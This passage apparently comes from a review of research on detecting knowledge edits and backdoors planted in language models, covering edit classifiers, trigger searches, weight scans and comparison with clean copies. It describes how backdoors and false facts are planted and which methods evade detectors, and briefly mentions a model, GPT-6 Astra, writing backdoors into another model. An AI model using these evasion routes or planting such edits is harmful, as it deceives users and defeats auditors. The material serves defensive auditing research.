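|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (control) | 49.8 | 49.6 | 48.0 | 46.2 |
| ROME | 96.6 | 92.7 | 98.0 | 90.7 |
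| MEMIT | 74.2 | 74.5 | 88.7 | 77.9 |
| MEND | 72.5 | 53.6 | 81.4 | 59.4 |
| MALMEN | 70.4 | 67.7 | 76.0 | 62.0 |

ROME edits are easier to detect because the model becomes unusually confident about the new answer. MALMEN raises this confidence only slightly, and MEND raises it for unedited facts too, so edited and unedited facts look more alike. Part of MEND's low score comes from giving the classifier hidden states as well as probabilities. On CounterFact edits to GPT-2 XL, using the probabilities alone raised F1 from 53.6 to 73.0.

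A tester who knows which public model the suspect model is based on can create training examples by editing the public model, then train the classifier on them and apply it to the suspect model. Youssef and colleagues tried this with versions of GPT-2 XL and GPT-J that others had trained to follow instructions. For ROME edits to GPT-2 XL, F1 was 95%, almost the same as before.

A harder test also used different collections of facts for training and testing. Classifiers still scored between 82.7 and 90.8 on ROME edits and between 70.4 and 76.8 on MEMIT edits. But a classifier trained on MALMEN's zsRE edits scored only 25.9 on MALMEN's CounterFact edits to GPT-J and 6.8 on those to GPT-2 XL, missing nearly all of the latter.

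The scores also depend on how many of the facts on the list are edited. About half were edited in these tests, while an attacker may have changed only a handful. For ROME edits to GPT-J on zsRE, precision was 98.6% and recall 97.4%, which implies that the classifier wrongly flagged about 1.4% of unedited facts. If a tester checked 10,000 facts and an attacker had changed ten of them, the classifier would find nearly all ten but also raise about 140 false alarms. At the error rate for MEMIT edits to GPT-2 XL on CounterFact, it would raise about 2,300. The classifier could still shorten a long list for someone to check by hand, if the attacker's fact was on it.

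Youssef and colleagues assumed that the tester knows which editor the attacker used, and left it to future work to detect whether a model has been edited at all. They also excluded editors such as GRACE that store edits in added modules, reasoning that a user can undo those edits by removing the module.

Mao and colleagues repeated this kind of test in May 2026, but only on GPT-2 XL and not on the newer models they had attacked. The classifier again detected ROME and MEMIT edits with high accuracy. But it had to be trained separately for each editing method and did poorly on methods it had not been trained on. It is unclear how well such a classifier works on a current model. A model that stores more facts will answer more unedited questions with high confidence, so a planted answer might stand out less.

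### Telling harmful edits from harmless ones

Finding an edited fact doesn't show that someone meant harm, since the developer may have updated it for good reason. In *Identifying Knowledge Editing Types in Large Language Models*, Li, Song and colleagues (2024) tried to distinguish harmful edits from ordinary updates. Their dataset has 1,157 edits and 275 questions about unedited facts. Four kinds of edit are harmful: misinformation, insults, bias and dangerous advice. The fifth is an ordinary factual update. A classifier had to assign each question to one of these five kinds or to the unedited group.

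Researchers edited Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 2 13B, Qwen2.5 7B and GPT-2 XL with three methods: fine-tuning of a single layer, GRACE's codebook, and UnKE, an editor for longer passages. Five classifiers used the edited model's last hidden state. Three others, meant for models available only through an online service, used the small language model BERT to process the question and answer. Two of these three also received the output probabilities. The average F1 was 0.745 on a scale from 0 to 1, and even the best result had an error rate of 13.8%.

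Much of this success seems to come from the topic of the question. The classifier that read only the text averaged about 0.78 across the twelve combinations of model and editor, compared with 0.82 for the best classifier that used hidden states. The harmful edits are mostly about violence, crime, insults and stereotypes, while the factual updates are about things like which office a politician held, so a reader could often guess the category from the question alone.

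The results for failed edits also suggest that the classifiers may be recognising topics rather than edits. After editing with UnKE, GPT-2 XL gave the planted answer 1.4% of the time, as often as before, but one of the classifiers still scored 0.81 on these edits. Li, Song and colleagues conclude that even a failed edit leaves recognisable traces. That may be true, but a classifier that recognises topics would score well here even if there were no traces. Similarly, GRACE's entries produced the planted answer to only 3% to 4% of reworded questions, but when the researchers tested all the classifiers on reworded questions, the average F1 rose slightly, to 0.753.

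A classifier of this kind could flag planted insults or dangerous advice, which a content filter might also catch, but it would probably have trouble with a falsehood that looks like a routine correction. The PoisonGPT edit, which changed the first person on the moon to Yuri Gagarin, has the same form as a factual update, and only someone who knows the history can tell that it is false. Deciding whether an edit is malicious therefore requires evidence from outside the model, such as a reliable source for the fact and a record of who made the edit and why.

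The classifiers did worst on unedited facts. The BERT classifier that made the fullest use of the output probabilities labelled about 31 of the roughly 83 unedited test questions as edits. Performance also fell sharply on models that nobody had edited. A tester who ran one of these classifiers on a clean model would therefore get many false alarms, so they can't reliably show whether a model contains any edits.

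They also trained classifiers on one editor's output and tested them on another's. In 111 of 144 comparisons, the score stayed above 60% of its original value, which they call promising. But 60% of a score of 0.8 is 0.48, so this result fits Mao and colleagues' conclusion that such detectors transfer poorly to unfamiliar editors.

### Searching for a backdoor's trigger

Checking facts is little help against a backdoor, because the tester has to find the trigger. If the tester finds one odd word that reliably makes the model comply with harmful requests, someone has probably tampered with the model deliberately.

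In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) measured how hard this search is. They fine-tuned backdoors into about 800 models with between 1 and 70 billion parameters. Their tester has the model's weights and knows which behaviour to look for, such as a failure to refuse, but has no clean copy of the model and no training data. Methods that used gradients to construct a trigger never found the planted one, and instead found strings that work as general jailbreaks.

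A simpler method did better. It inserted each of about 24,000 random tokens into about 150 prompts and ranked the tokens by how often the unwanted behaviour followed. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 tests and in the top three in 17. These figures overstate how well the method works, because the researchers had added the planted trigger to the list of candidates. A tester can try every token in a model's vocabulary to find a one-token trigger, but searching for phrases is much harder, because 24,000 tokens can form 576 million two-token phrases.

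A high score didn't prove that a token was the trigger. In one backdoored version of Llama 3.1 8B, the median token unrelated to the backdoor led the model to comply with 53% of harmful requests. In a version of Qwen3 4B, so many other tokens worked that the planted trigger ranked 345th. Hughes and colleagues removed most of the false candidates by measuring how each token affected the link between the model's parameters and its refusals. They also suggest treating a model this easy to jailbreak as suspicious in itself. That is a reasonable warning sign, but careless fine-tuning can weaken refusals too.

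The backdoors did change scores on one general benchmark, TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods. Scores differed by up to 10% from those of a matching clean model, while scores on three other tests mostly stayed within 2.5%. But the tester in this scenario has no matching clean model, and so would not know what score to expect.

A backdoor triggered by a topic can be easier to find than one triggered by exact words, because related topics also activate it. In one model with a backdoor for "Joe Biden", the names of Donald Trump and Barack Obama activated it up to 97% of the time. Related topics should also activate the concept edits of Grimes and colleagues. But Hughes and colleagues consider one topic-based attack the hardest of all to find. It makes the model produce negative text about a particular person whenever that person comes up, so a tester who doesn't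 suspect that person won't know whom to ask about. A planted false fact is hard to find for the same reason.

On the Alignment Forum, an AI safety research website, Qin, Hua and colleagues describe trying to work backwards from a known bad behaviour to the topic that triggers it. They looked for changes to the model's hidden state that produce the behaviour without any trigger, then compared these changes with internal features they could interpret. The method recovered the triggers of simple artificial backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

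Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that doesn't need to know the trigger or the behaviour it causes. The scanner relies on three signs. First, a backdoored model tends to memorise the examples used to install the backdoor, and can reproduce parts of them, including the trigger. Second, the model attends to the trigger almost independently of the rest of the prompt, and the trigger makes the output far more predictable if the backdoor always produces the same response. Third, an incomplete or altered trigger often still works, so the scanner doesn't have to recover it exactly.

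The scanner first gives the model the special markers that normally frame a conversation, which prompts the model to produce memorised text. It then selects the pieces that stand out, scores each one by the signs above and returns a ranked list of possible triggers. The scanner only needs to run the model, without training it or computing gradients. *Extracting and Reconstructing LLM Backdoor Triggers* (2026) describes the full method.

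Microsoft tested the scanner on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), it identified 36 of 41 backdoored models and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. It also recovered a working trigger for most of six models that had learned to write insecure code. Such models are harder to scan because their output varies, and Microsoft says the scanner works best when the trigger always leads to the same response. With only 13 clean models, the true false-alarm rate could still be well above zero.

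Relying on memorised text is another weakness. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports a check on a model whose backdoor responds to an obsessive interest in Harry Potter. Of 512 texts the model produced without a prompt, only one related to the backdoor, and that text would not have activated it. The check covered only the sampling step and a single backdoor, but it suggests that topic-based triggers leak much less than fixed phrases. Hughes and colleagues add that the scanner's design assumes one fixed phrase at the start of the prompt.

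There is little evidence about edited models. Microsoft says it planted its test backdoors by fine-tuning, including LoRA and QLoRA, and does not mention editing. The memorisation step seems the most likely to fail on an edited model. Fine-tuning trains a model on the poisoned examples, so the model can learn to repeat them. BadEdit computes a weight change from 15 examples, and GPT-6 Astra wrote its backdoors without any, so the edited model may have no memorised examples to output.

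The other signs could survive an edit. A trigger that always makes the model answer "negative" would still make the output more predictable, so the scanner might recognise the trigger if someone supplied it as a candidate. Partial triggers also worked to some extent in Fogel and colleagues' small Engram model. But Sutton and colleagues' neuron rarely responds even to close variants of its prompt, so the scanner can use neither memorised examples nor partial matches to find it.

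## Can a malicious edit be found from the weights alone?

A planted answer remains in the model's weights even if no tester asks about it. An auditor without a clean copy of the model can't subtract its weights to isolate the change, and a single feed-forward matrix contains millions of numbers that mean nothing to a human reader. But ROME and similar editors change a matrix in a recognisable way, and some of their changes are strong enough to stand out from the rest of the matrix.

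In *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested how much an auditor can learn from the weights alone. They edited facts one at a time into GPT-2 XL, GPT-J, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. Then they looked for signs that a weight matrix contained an edit, and tried to work out the planted answer without knowing the question.

### Signs of an edited matrix

ROME's change has rank one, so it adds some multiple of the same row to every row of the matrix. If most of the multiples have the same sign, the change pushes most rows in the same direction and the rows become more alike. Youssef and colleagues measured this by averaging the cosine similarity over all pairs of rows. The cosine similarity of two rows is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

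The size of the effect depends on how evenly the multiples are split between positive and negative. If a share p of them is positive, two randomly chosen rows move the same way with probability p² + (1 − p)² and opposite ways with probability 2p(1 − p). The difference is (2p − 1)², which is 0.36 when p is 0.8 and zero when p is 0.5. With an even split, the increases and decreases in similarity between rows roughly cancel out.

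In GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, more than 80% of the rows moved in the same direction, while in Llama 3 the split was almost even. ROME raised the average similarity in GPT-2 XL from 0.00009 to between 0.0055 and 0.018, depending on the kind of fact, which is about 60 to 200 times the original value. In GPT-J it rose to between 8 and 27 times the original value, and in Llama 3 it stayed within a millionth of zero.

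The raised values are still small, but far above those of the unedited layers in the same GPT models. An auditor could therefore find the edited layer by comparing the suspect model's layers with each other. The auditor would find nothing this way on Llama 3, so the increase in row similarity seems to be more a peculiarity of the older models than a general effect of editing.

Singular values can also reveal an edit. Any matrix is a sum of rank-one components, and the singular value of a component measures how strongly it contributes. A large rank-one edit should therefore appear among the strongest components. In GPT-2 XL, the strongest component of the edited matrix pointed in almost exactly the same direction as the edit, with a cosine similarity of 0.98. In GPT-J, the similarity was 0.77 for the strongest component and 0.45 for the next. In Llama 3, no single component matched the edit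 well, and the first four had similarities between 0.20 and 0.37.

An auditor can't make that comparison without already having the edit, but can remove the matrix's strongest components and see how much the model's text changes. Youssef and colleagues had the model continue 100 Wikipedia passages unrelated to the edits by five tokens each. They repeated this for each number of removed components from 0 to 15 and counted the distinct continuations of each passage. GPT-J averaged 2.46 distinct continuations per passage with the edited matrix and 1.37 with the original. Llama 3 averaged 1.84 and 1.36.

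The count can't fall below one. Measured from that minimum, the variation was about four times as large after editing in GPT-J and more than twice as large in Llama 3. Unlike row similarity, this test responds to edits in Llama 3, and the auditor doesn't have to guess the edited subject. But these figures are averages, and Youssef and colleagues give no threshold or false-alarm rate. An auditor with one suspect model would need to know what count is normal for it. Other layers of the same model might provide a baseline, but the experiment compared each edited matrix only with its own original.

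Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *One Mask to Rule Them All*, found that edits to different facts also depend on many of the same positions in the matrix. They trained a mask, a fixed set of positions to set to zero, on 3,000 edits and applied it to edits it had not been trained on. They trained a separate mask for each combination of editing method (ROME or MEMIT) and model (GPT-2 XL, Llama 3.2 3B or Qwen2.5 7B). Zeroing between 4.5% and 15.3% of the matrix made the original answer more likely than the planted one again for 68% to 82% of the new edits. If each edit relied on its own positions, a mask learned from other edits should not have worked so often.

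They attribute this to the strength of the signal an edit adds, which makes later layers attend too strongly to it. In GPT-2 XL, planted answers had an average probability of 0.87 after a ROME edit, while the original answers had averaged 0.045 before editing. In Llama 3.2, the corresponding averages were 0.0002 and 0.00002, a much weaker effect relative to the variation between facts. Holmov and colleagues suggest that the shared positions could help with detection. However, the mask alone does not detect an edit, because an auditor has to ask the edited question to notice that the mask changes the answer.

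### Extracting the planted answer with EditScope

An auditor who knows that a matrix contains an edit may still not know what the edit was for, or which question triggers the planted answer. Youssef and colleagues' method, EditScope, retrains another part of the model so that the model gives the planted answer without being asked the question.

The auditor first makes hundreds of example edits with known answers and saves the edited matrix from each. The auditor then adds five new, meaningless tokens to the model's vocabulary and gives them random vectors. These tokens are the only input the model receives during the procedure.

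EditScope then trains on the saved matrices. It puts each one in its place in the model, runs the model on the five tokens and compares the prediction with the answer that the edit planted. It adjusts the other weights of a single layer to make that answer more likely, but never changes the edited matrix. Since the input is always the same, the model can only get the right answer from the matrix. After training, the auditor inserts the suspect matrix and reads the prediction.

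Youssef and colleagues trained EditScope on 600 edits covering 20 relations, such as "was born in" or "plays the sport". They tested it on 300 new edits with the same relations and 330 with relations not used in training. The table shows the percentage of edits for which EditScope gave the planted answer.

| Editor | Model | Same relations | New relations |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | GPT-2 XL | 99.4 | 99.7 |
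| ROME | GPT-J | 97.6 | 94.4 |
| ROME | Llama 3 8B | 96.5 | 91.2 |
| ROME | Qwen2.5 7B | 91.2 | 87.5 |
| MEND | GPT-2 XL | 99.5 | 99.2 |
| MEND | GPT-J | 99.7 | 99.5 |
| MEMIT | Qwen2.5 7B | 91.2 | 83.4 |
| MEMIT | Mistral 7B | 66.2 | 61.2 |
| AlphaEdit | GPT-2 XL | 1.9 | 0.3 |
| AlphaEdit | Llama 3 8B | 2.8 | 0.1 |

For ROME, these figures come from training the layer that contains the edited matrix. The other editing methods change five or six matrices, so Youssef and colleagues trained the layer just before the first edited matrix. Training a layer after the edit worked less well the further that layer was from the edit.

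The results for new relations slightly overstate accuracy. The same cities and countries serve as false answers for many relations, so some of the answers in this test had probably appeared in training. Accuracy dropped slightly on a second collection of facts, which has longer answers.

Youssef and colleagues attribute the high scores to overfitting, in which the edited matrix promotes the planted answer so strongly that a retrained layer can recover it. AlphaEdit overfits less and leaves the answer less prominent. The singular values support this explanation. To undo a ROME edit in Llama 3, removing the 15 strongest components, the most they tried, worked best, while undoing an AlphaEdit edit required removing 2,162.

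The update formula suggests a further reason. A ROME edit affects another input only to the extent that the input's key overlaps with the edited subject's key. EditScope always feeds in the same five tokens, so it needs a key that overlaps with the keys of hundreds of different subjects. This is possible if the subjects' keys have much in common, as the keys of names probably do. AlphaEdit's projection removes the directions that ordinary facts use. Those directions may include most of what the subjects' keys share, in which case no single input would be affected by all the edits.

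Whatever the cause, an attacker might choose AlphaEdit simply because it does less damage to other answers than MEMIT, without having heard of EditScope.

For ROME edits, the auditor can also try to identify the relation. Youssef and colleagues compressed each edited matrix to 50 numbers and trained a simple classifier on them. With two possible relations, its accuracy was 99% for GPT-2 XL and 92% for Llama 3. With 30 relations, accuracy fell to 65% and 27%, compared with about 4% for guessing. An auditor might therefore learn that an edit planted "Paris" as somebody's place of death, but not who that person is. The methods that recover the subject use the difference between the suspect model and a clean copy.

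### What the auditor needs to know beforehand

To use EditScope, an auditor has to know which matrix to insert. Row similarity can identify it in the GPT models, but not in Llama 3, where the auditor would have to try one layer after another. The auditor also has to know or guess the editing method, because Youssef and colleagues trained and tested EditScope on edits from the same method each time.

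A more serious problem is that Youssef and colleagues made every example by editing the original model, which an auditor may not have. An auditor without a clean copy can only edit the suspect model, so every example would contain the attacker's edit as well as the new one. They did not test EditScope under these conditions. An auditor who has the original can make proper examples, but could also subtract the original's matrix from the suspect's, which requires no training.

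EditScope is therefore useful in fewer cases than the accuracy figures suggest. Someone might train it while the original model is available and share the trained layer with people who later come across altered copies. It might also help if whoever republished the model had both edited and fine-tuned it, because subtracting the original weights would then give a mixture of the two changes. But EditScope has no published results on fine-tuned models, and fine-tuning would alter the matrices it examines.

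EditScope also cannot tell whether a model has been edited. It was trained and tested only on edited matrices and has no "none" option, so it would presumably name a city or profession even when given a clean matrix. Each example contained only one edit, so it is unclear which answer EditScope would return for a model with a hundred planted facts, or for one where the attacker had hidden a falsehood among accurate corrections.

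### Detectors for fine-tuned backdoors

Those experiments all used false facts. Most research on finding backdoors in weights concerns models that an attacker fine-tuned rather than edited. Much of it is on LoRA adapters, which are small matrices that modify a model and that people share separately from it. Multiplying an adapter's two matrices gives the exact change it makes to a weight matrix. A detector that reads only the adapter therefore has the difference between the clean and altered weights, which the auditor of a complete model lacks.

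These detectors look for changes concentrated in a few strong components. The reasoning is that a backdoor links a trigger to a response, which is simpler than most ordinary tasks. In *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) computed five statistics for each of the four attention matrices in one layer, including the strongest component's share of the total singular values. For each of three models with 2 to 3 billion parameters, they calibrated a classifier on 400 clean and 100 backdoored adapters. It then sorted 100 new adapters correctly. However, the new backdoors used the same two kinds of trigger as those in the calibration set.

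An attacker may use a method the auditor hasn't seen, so *Z-PEFT* (Pitzalis, Shenaj and colleagues, 2026) tests its detector on attacks left out of the training data. The detector computes 16 statistics for every attention head, including the eight largest singular values, and passes them to a simple classifier. The paper reports AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen backdoored adapter scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. Random guessing would give an AUROC of 0.5.

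| Adapters tested on Llama 2 7B | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Attacks and adapter types used in training | 0.999 |
| News-sorting adapters, one attack left out | 0.91–0.99 |
| Instruction-following adapters, an attack left out | 0.64 |
| AdaLoRA adapters, none of this type in training | 0.26 |

The last figure is worse than guessing because the detector usually gave clean AdaLoRA adapters higher scores than backdoored ones. AdaLoRA spreads a change across components differently from ordinary LoRA, so the detector had evidently learned what is normal for LoRA rather than what all backdoors have in common. In the news-sorting test, Pitzalis and colleagues used a version of Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues' method with only five statistics in total, and it averaged 0.47.

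Larger models also seem harder to check. Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, trained clean and backdoored adapters for Qwen2.5 and measured how unevenly each adapter's changes were distributed over its matrices. This measure separated the two groups perfectly on the 1.5-billion-parameter model. On the 7-billion-parameter model, its AUROC fell to 0.65 because the random starting point of training affected the measure more than the backdoor did. The 0.65 is a rough estimate, since there were only four clean adapters at that size.

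The threshold for flagging an adapter as suspicious didn't carry over between adapter sizes either. A threshold set for rank-16 adapters caught no backdoors at rank 8 and flagged every clean adapter at rank 32. Testing how the adapters behaved on a set of likely trigger phrases transferred to the larger model without adjustment, though it worked best when the phrases shared words with the real trigger.

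A much larger programme came to a similar conclusion. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, funded several teams from 2020 to develop backdoor detectors and tested them on models the teams had not seen. The final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), states that weight analysis is fast and works best on smaller models when the defender has reference models for comparison. It is much less effective on large models, because the traces of a backdoor are no longer statistically significant. The report describes searching for the trigger as arguably more successful, but adds that large language models have made the traditional detection methods obsolete.

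### Reading the trigger from a fine-tuned model

A detector can also try to name the trigger. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) does this for fully fine-tuned models without running the suspect model. Both naming the trigger and deciding whether there is a backdoor require the trusted base model and about five clean fine-tuned versions of it, so the method does not work from the suspect model's weights alone.

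The method subtracts a trusted model's weight matrices from those of the suspect model. For each token in the vocabulary, it then multiplies this difference by the vector that normally represents the token at the layer's input. If the resulting vector is long, fine-tuning strongly changed how the layer responds to that token.

The raw lengths are misleading because fine-tuning tends to affect the same tokens whatever the task. Even for two unrelated clean models, the lengths had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore measures how many standard deviations the length for each token lies above the average for the clean models, and returns the token with the highest score.

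In all 14 ordinary backdoors that Khilar counts in the main result, the highest-scoring token was part of the trigger phrase. The highest score can also be used to detect whether a model has a backdoor. It flagged every backdoored model, but at first it also flagged two of six clean models, both trained with a different learning rate from the reference models. Adjusting the score for the overall size of the changes removed both false alarms, and it still flagged every backdoored model.

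Khilar's models have at most half a billion parameters, and all the backdoors made the model agree with a user's wrong answer. An attacker who knows how the score works can defeat it without weakening the backdoor. Restoring all the scanned weights to their original values left the attack success rate at 97%, so the score appears to detect a side effect of the training.

None of these methods would carry over easily to knowledge edits. ROME and BadEdit change the second matrix of a feed-forward layer. Khilar's method examines the matrices that a token's vector enters first, which these edits leave unchanged, so it would have nothing to measure. The detectors by Puertolas Merenciano and Pitzalis and their colleagues examine only attention matrices. The second feed-forward matrix is worth examining more closely even for fine-tuned backdoors. When Lelle replaced its activity in the middle and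 later layers of a backdoored model, the response to the trigger fell from 73% to 3%.

The underlying idea suits edits well, because few changes are more concentrated than a rank-one edit. An auditor who had the change by itself could probably recognise it as an edit easily. Without a clean copy of the model, it is hard to separate the change from the rest of the matrix, a step the adapter detectors didn't need.

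### Backdoors that resist detection

Better detectors may not be enough against an attacker who designs the change to stay hidden. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) proves that, under a standard assumption about computational hardness, an image classifier can contain a backdoor that no efficient algorithm can reliably detect, even with access to all the weights. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) shows that, for a large class of feedforward networks, backdoored and honestly trained models can be so close statistically that even a detector with unlimited computing power could not reliably tell them apart.

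These proofs concern specially constructed backdoors. Neither shows that edits made with ordinary methods are as hard to detect, and ROME's edits to GPT-2 XL clearly aren't. But the proofs rule out a test of the weights that catches every backdoor, so a scan that finds nothing can't prove that a model is clean.

More encouragingly, Kaneko (2026) proves in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that a defender can learn which inputs trigger a backdoor if it entered the model only through the labels of its training examples. The defender needs the model's weights and as many labelled examples as the attacker used. To install the backdoor, the training procedure had to learn from labelled examples which inputs contain the trigger, so the defender can run the same procedure and learn the same rule. Any rule too hard for the defender to learn this way was also too hard for the attacker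 to install.

Kaneko tested this on four chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and found no backdoor that both worked and resisted reconstruction. The defender still needs examples of triggered inputs, for instance from an earlier attack, and someone who has just downloaded a model has none. The proof also explicitly excludes attackers who write to the weights directly, so its guarantee doesn't apply to knowledge edits, which are made that way.

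## What does comparison with a clean copy show?

An auditor who has a clean copy can subtract its weights from those of the suspect model. The difference is zero in any unchanged matrix, so any nonzero values are the change itself. This exposes even the one-neuron edit of Sutton and colleagues, which a benchmark would almost never activate. The same subtraction works row by row on memory tables.

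Learning what the change does is the hard part. A ROME edit to Llama 3 8B alters one matrix of about 59 million numbers, and no single number in it represents the Space Needle or Paris. Goel, Kim and colleagues note in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (2025) that such differences can't generally be interpreted directly. Changes made by locate-then-edit methods are an exception, because the methods' formulas tie the change to the keys of the edited subjects.

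### Recovering the edited subjects

Sun and colleagues used this link to identify the subjects of ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit edits. They present their method as an attack on privacy. If a developer used an editor to remove somebody's phone number from a model, anyone with both the original and edited versions could find out whose number it was and ask the original for it. An auditor can use the same method to identify the subject of a suspect edit, as Sun and colleagues also suggest.

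They start by rewriting MEMIT's change as

ΔW = R (I + Kᵀ C⁻¹ K)⁻¹ Kᵀ C⁻¹

The columns of K are the edited subjects' keys, the columns of R are the residuals, and I is the identity matrix. The rank of ΔW equals the number of edits, as long as no key or residual is a linear combination of the others. That is a safe assumption when a layer has thousands of dimensions and the attacker has made a hundred edits. Models store weights at limited precision, so the auditor counts the singular values clearly above the rounding noise.

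Multiplying ΔW by C cancels the C⁻¹ at the end of the formula, so every row of ΔW C is a weighted sum of the edited subjects' keys. The auditor doesn't know R and so can't separate the keys, but can use the rows to recover their span, the set of all their weighted sums.

The auditor then runs each candidate subject through the clean copy in a generic sentence, such as one about the subject's mother tongue, to get its key. Each candidate's score is the length of the part of its key that lies in the span, divided by the key's full length. Scores range from 0, for a key at right angles to the span, to 1, for a key inside it. If the rank is N, the auditor picks the N highest-scoring candidates.

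In the two-dimensional example from the opening section, C was the identity matrix and the difference was [[−1, 0], [2, 0]]. Both rows are multiples of (1, 0), so the difference has rank one and the auditor looks for a single subject whose key points along (1, 0). Candidates with keys (1, 0), (0.6, 0.8) and (0, 1) score 1, 0.6 and 0.

The second version of the example shows why C is needed. In it, C was [[1, 0.5], [0.5, 1]] and every row of the change was a multiple of (1, −0.5). An auditor who ignored C would give the top score to any subject whose key pointed in that direction, instead of to the true subject. Multiplying (1, −0.5) by C gives (0.75, 0), which points along (1, 0) again.

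A generic sentence is good enough for computing a subject's key because the key barely depends on the words around the subject. In a test with ten subjects and ten sentence templates, more than half of the model's attention went to the subject's own tokens. AlphaEdit's formula contains a projection matrix instead of C, so the auditor applies the same projection to each candidate's key and compares the result directly with the rows of ΔW.

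Sun and colleagues edited up to 100 facts at once, drawn from the first 2,000 entries of CounterFact or zsRE, and used the subjects of those 2,000 entries as candidates. The table shows the percentage of edited subjects they recovered after 100 edits. Guessing would recover 5%. The last two columns are for a simpler method that uses only how much the two models' outputs differ for each candidate.

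| Model | Editor | Weights, CounterFact | Weights, zsRE | Outputs, CounterFact | Outputs, zsRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | MEMIT | 95 | 99 | 88 | 92 |
| GPT-J | AlphaEdit | 96 | 99 | 86 | 96 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | MEMIT | 99 | 99 | 68 | 69 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | AlphaEdit | 99 | 99 | 45 | 43 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | MEMIT | 94 | 98 | 59 | 58 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | AlphaEdit | 95 | 99 | 51 | 55 |

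EditScope failed on nearly all AlphaEdit edits, while subtracting the clean copy reveals the edited subject almost every time. Subtraction also found the subject of every ROME edit, but that result comes from only five single edits for each combination of model and dataset.

Longer candidate lists reduced recall only slightly. When Sun and colleagues added names from the film database IMDb until the list had 10 million entries, recall for Llama 3 on CounterFact fell from 99% to 96%. The extra candidates may have been easy to rule out, since many CounterFact subjects are places or companies rather than people.

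The method also had a recall of 95% to 100% on the combined change from ten successive batches of 100 edits. This test is less demanding than it sounds because, if the list again had 2,000 subjects, picking 1,000 at random would have found about half of the edited ones.

Besides the two models, an auditor needs an estimate of C, the editing method and a list of candidate subjects. The estimate of C is the easiest to get, because 100 text samples were enough for MEMIT, and they didn't have to come from the text that the editor had used. If the editing method is unknown, trying both versions of the calculation would cover all three editors. The candidate list is the main constraint, because the method returns the N closest candidates even if the true subject is missing, and the auditor might notice the problem only from their low scores. Decoy subjects mixed into an update can also make it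 harder to tell which subject the attacker edited, though the change itself stays visible.

The rank is useful even without a good list. If a developer announces 100 corrections and the difference has rank 101, somebody has probably made an unannounced edit. But the rank counts keys rather than harmful changes, and a single BadEdit backdoor can raise it by as much as 30. Since BadEdit builds on MEMIT's formula, a list of possible trigger words might expose the trigger, but Sun and colleagues tested the method only on facts. The scattered changes that GPT-6 Astra wrote into Qwen2.5 don't follow any such formula, so they contain no keys for the method to recover.

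### Finding the question

Knowing that somebody edited the Space Needle doesn't reveal whether the planted claim concerns its location, its height or its owner. Sun and colleagues identify the relation by looking for the question on which the model has become much more certain. They measure uncertainty by the entropy H of the model's next-token probabilities, which is close to zero when one token has nearly all the probability. For each recovered subject, they try 1,000 candidate prompts on both models and compute

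score = (H_before − H_after) / H_after

with a tiny constant in the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. Suppose the entropy for the Space Needle's location falls from 3 to 0.1, while the entropy for its height falls from 3 to 1.5. The location prompt scores 29 and the height prompt scores 1. Dividing by H_after favours prompts where the edited model is almost certain, which is what editors aim for.

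After 100 MEMIT edits to Llama 3 with CounterFact, the true prompt ranked first for 51% of subjects and in the top 20 for 94%. With zsRE, whose prompts are full questions, the figures were 33% and 76%. Results were worst for Qwen2.5 on zsRE, at 8% and 55%.

Sun and colleagues also report a semantic similarity of 88% for Llama 3 on CounterFact. This is the average similarity in meaning between the true prompt and the five highest-ranked candidates, as judged by a separate language model. The measure is lenient, since Qwen2.5 scored 78% on zsRE even though the true prompt ranked first only 8% of the time.

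The clean copy matters less for finding the prompt than for finding the subject. When Sun and colleagues chose the prompts on which the edited Llama 3 had the lowest entropy, without using the original model, the true prompt was in the top 20 for 92% of CounterFact subjects, compared with 94% when they used it. The comparison mainly helped to rank the true prompt first, raising the rate from 35% to 51%.

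Some of the misses would still help an auditor. For an edit about where the band Anaal Nathrakh was created, the true prompt ranked only 17th, behind prompts about where its headquarters are and where it was developed. The edit had evidently spread to those questions, so asking them might also produce the planted place. In a smaller, more serious group of failures, the edit made the model less certain instead of more, and the true prompt fell to between 700th and 1,000th.

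Once the auditor has the subject and a shortlist of prompts, they can give the same prompts to both models. If the clean copy answers "Seattle" and the suspect model answers "Paris", the auditor has found the edit and can check the answer against a reliable source. Sun and colleagues found that, with 20 prompts per subject, the whole procedure recovered the original answer for 74% to 81% of MEMIT edits from CounterFact and 42% to 65% of those from zsRE.

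### When someone has also fine-tuned the model

Many republished models differ from the original for a legitimate reason, such as fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning changes almost every weight, so the difference usually has full rank, and its rank no longer gives the number of edits.

Planted facts, like backdoors, can survive later fine-tuning. In *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2025) tested 254 combinations of model, dataset, editor, number of edits and fine-tuning method. Edits generally decayed, but by very different amounts. After 1,000 MEMIT edits from zsRE, full fine-tuning on reasoning questions lowered the edits' success rate from 99.1% to 98.7% in GPT-J and from 51.4% to 10.2% in Llama 2. For AlphaEdit's edits to Llama 2, the rate fell from 93.2% to 50.5% after fine-tuning with LoRA. An auditor therefore can't assume that a fine-tuned model has lost its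 edits, even when comparison with the clean copy can no longer separate them from the changes made by fine-tuning.

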